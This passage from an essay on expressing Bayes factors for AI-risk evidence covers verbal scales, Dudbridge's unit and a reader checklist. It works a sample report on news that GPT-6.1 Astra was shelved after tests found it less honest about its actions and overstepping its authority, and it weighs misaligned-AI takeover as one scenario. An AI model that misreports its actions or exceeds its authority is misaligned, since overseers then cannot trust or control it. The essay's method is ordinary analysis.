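ENFSI offers a second wording, that the findings are "slightly more probable" under one hypothesis than the other. Morrison and colleagues think only this kind of phrase expresses a likelihood ratio, because "support for a hypothesis" doesn't refer to the probability of the evidence. None of the 17 papers tested this wording. An author can avoid the problem by writing that the evidence is "about twice as probable if we are heading for a catastrophe as if we are not", which gives both the number and its meaning.

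Different scales also use the same words for different amounts of evidence. Dudbridge (2022), in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, compares several from statistics, including those of the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, of Kass and Raftery, and of Steven Goodman, who wrote for doctors. Here they are next to ENFSI's:

| Ratio | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Goodman | ENFSI |
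|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Bare mention | Bare mention | Weak | Weak |
| 15 | Strong | Positive | Strong | Moderate |
| 50 | Very strong | Strong | Very strong | Moderate |

Somebody who reads that the evidence for AI risk is "strong" can't tell whether the author means 15 or 5,000.

Dudbridge would replace the words with a unit of evidence. The same evidence changes a probability most when the probability is near 50% and least when it is near 0% or 100%. The size of the change falls off fastest at 21% and 79%, so Dudbridge calls a belief between 50% and 79% weaker and one above 79% stronger. One unit is the smallest likelihood ratio that would turn any weaker belief into a stronger one, which is 3.73. On a log scale, a ratio of 10 is then 1.7 units, and X's ratio of 2.1 is 0.6 units.

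The unit is less arbitrary than an adjective, but it comes from an argument about beliefs near 50%. One unit moves a sceptic from 0.12% to 0.45%, which is hardly a change from weaker to stronger belief. Bits also measure the strength of evidence, and they don't rely on that argument.

### A complete report on GPT-6.1 Astra

An author following this advice could report on the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as follows, using the illustrative likelihoods and weights of readers X and Y.

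- Hypotheses: AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control at some time, compared with AI never doing so. The first is on top of the ratio.
- Evidence: press reports of 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in its own tests, the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and overstepped its authority. The author has not seen the test results.
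- Background: everything published up to 27 September, including the attack on Hugging Face and the incident of 20 September. The standard arguments about AI risk are in the prior.
- Basis: the author's own judgement, made after the news came out. No data exist on how often such news precedes a catastrophe.

| Scenario | Likelihood of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI | 0.9 |
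| Catastrophe: people misuse AI | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe: gradual loss of control | 0.5 |
| Good outcome: alignment is easy | 0.3 |
| Good outcome: AI progress is slow | 0.4 |
| Good outcome: alignment is hard but solved | 0.9 |

- Result: the Bayes factor depends on how probable the reader thinks each scenario is. It is 2.1 for a reader like X, who expects any catastrophe to be a takeover and any good outcome to come easily. It is 0.73 for a reader like Y, who expects a good outcome to take hard work. No choice of weights can take it below 0.56 or above 3.

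| Bayes factor | Posterior from 0.12% | Posterior from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (lowest possible) | 0.07% | 12% |
| 0.73 (Y's weights) | 0.09% | 16% |
| 2.1 (X's weights) | 0.25% | 34% |
| 3 (highest possible) | 0.36% | 43% |

- Sensitivity: the least certain figure is the 0.3 for "alignment is easy". Raising it to 0.6 would lower X's factor to 1.4 and Y's to 0.71.
- Limits: the likelihoods assume that the six scenarios cover everything. Nobody should multiply these factors by a ratio for another story about the same tests, and the author will revise them if OpenAI publishes the results.

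The report takes up about a page, which is a lot for one news story that moves most readers by at most about one bit of evidence. Nobody would write one every week, so it makes more sense for a few important events a year, or for a group of related ones.

A policymaker can use the report without settling the argument between X and Y. The precaution from the section on choosing a number was worth buying if the probability of catastrophe was above 5%. An official who starts at 0.12% ends at 0.36% at most, and should still refuse. One who starts at 20% ends at 12% at least, and should still buy. Working backwards from 5% shows that this news could change the decision only for someone whose prior is between 1.7% and 8.7%. Within that range, the decision can depend on whose weights the official uses. With X's weights, people who started between 2.4% and 5% should now buy, and with Y's, people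 who started between 5% and 6.7% should now stop.

The policymaker can't learn from the report how probable a catastrophe is, because it contains no prior of its own. Averaging X's and Y's factors in bits doesn't help, because the result, a factor of about 1.2, looks like mild evidence for catastrophe but is neither reader's view. A policymaker who wants a single factor has to decide how probable each scenario is, or ask advisers to. The report also doesn't estimate how much a real precaution, which might fail, would reduce the risk.

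### Judging someone else's ratio

ENFSI publishes an audit template alongside its guideline so that laboratories can check their reports. A reader who comes across a likelihood ratio for AI risk could use a shorter list:

1. Which two hypotheses does the ratio compare, and which is on top? A ratio for "this model is deceptive" is not a ratio for catastrophe.
2. What exactly did the author observe, and would they have published a ratio if the result had gone the other way?
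3. When does the counting start, and what did the author's prior already include?
4. How probable does the author think the same news would be if everything turned out well? Without that figure there is no ratio.
5. Which of the numbers come from data, which from experience the author can describe, and which are guesses?
6. Did the author write down the likelihoods before the news arrived?
7. How much does the ratio change if the author alters the shakiest number, or uses an opponent's weights for the scenarios?
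8. Has another ratio in the same calculation already counted this evidence?
9. If the ratio is very large, how much chance did the author allow for having misunderstood the other side's hypothesis?
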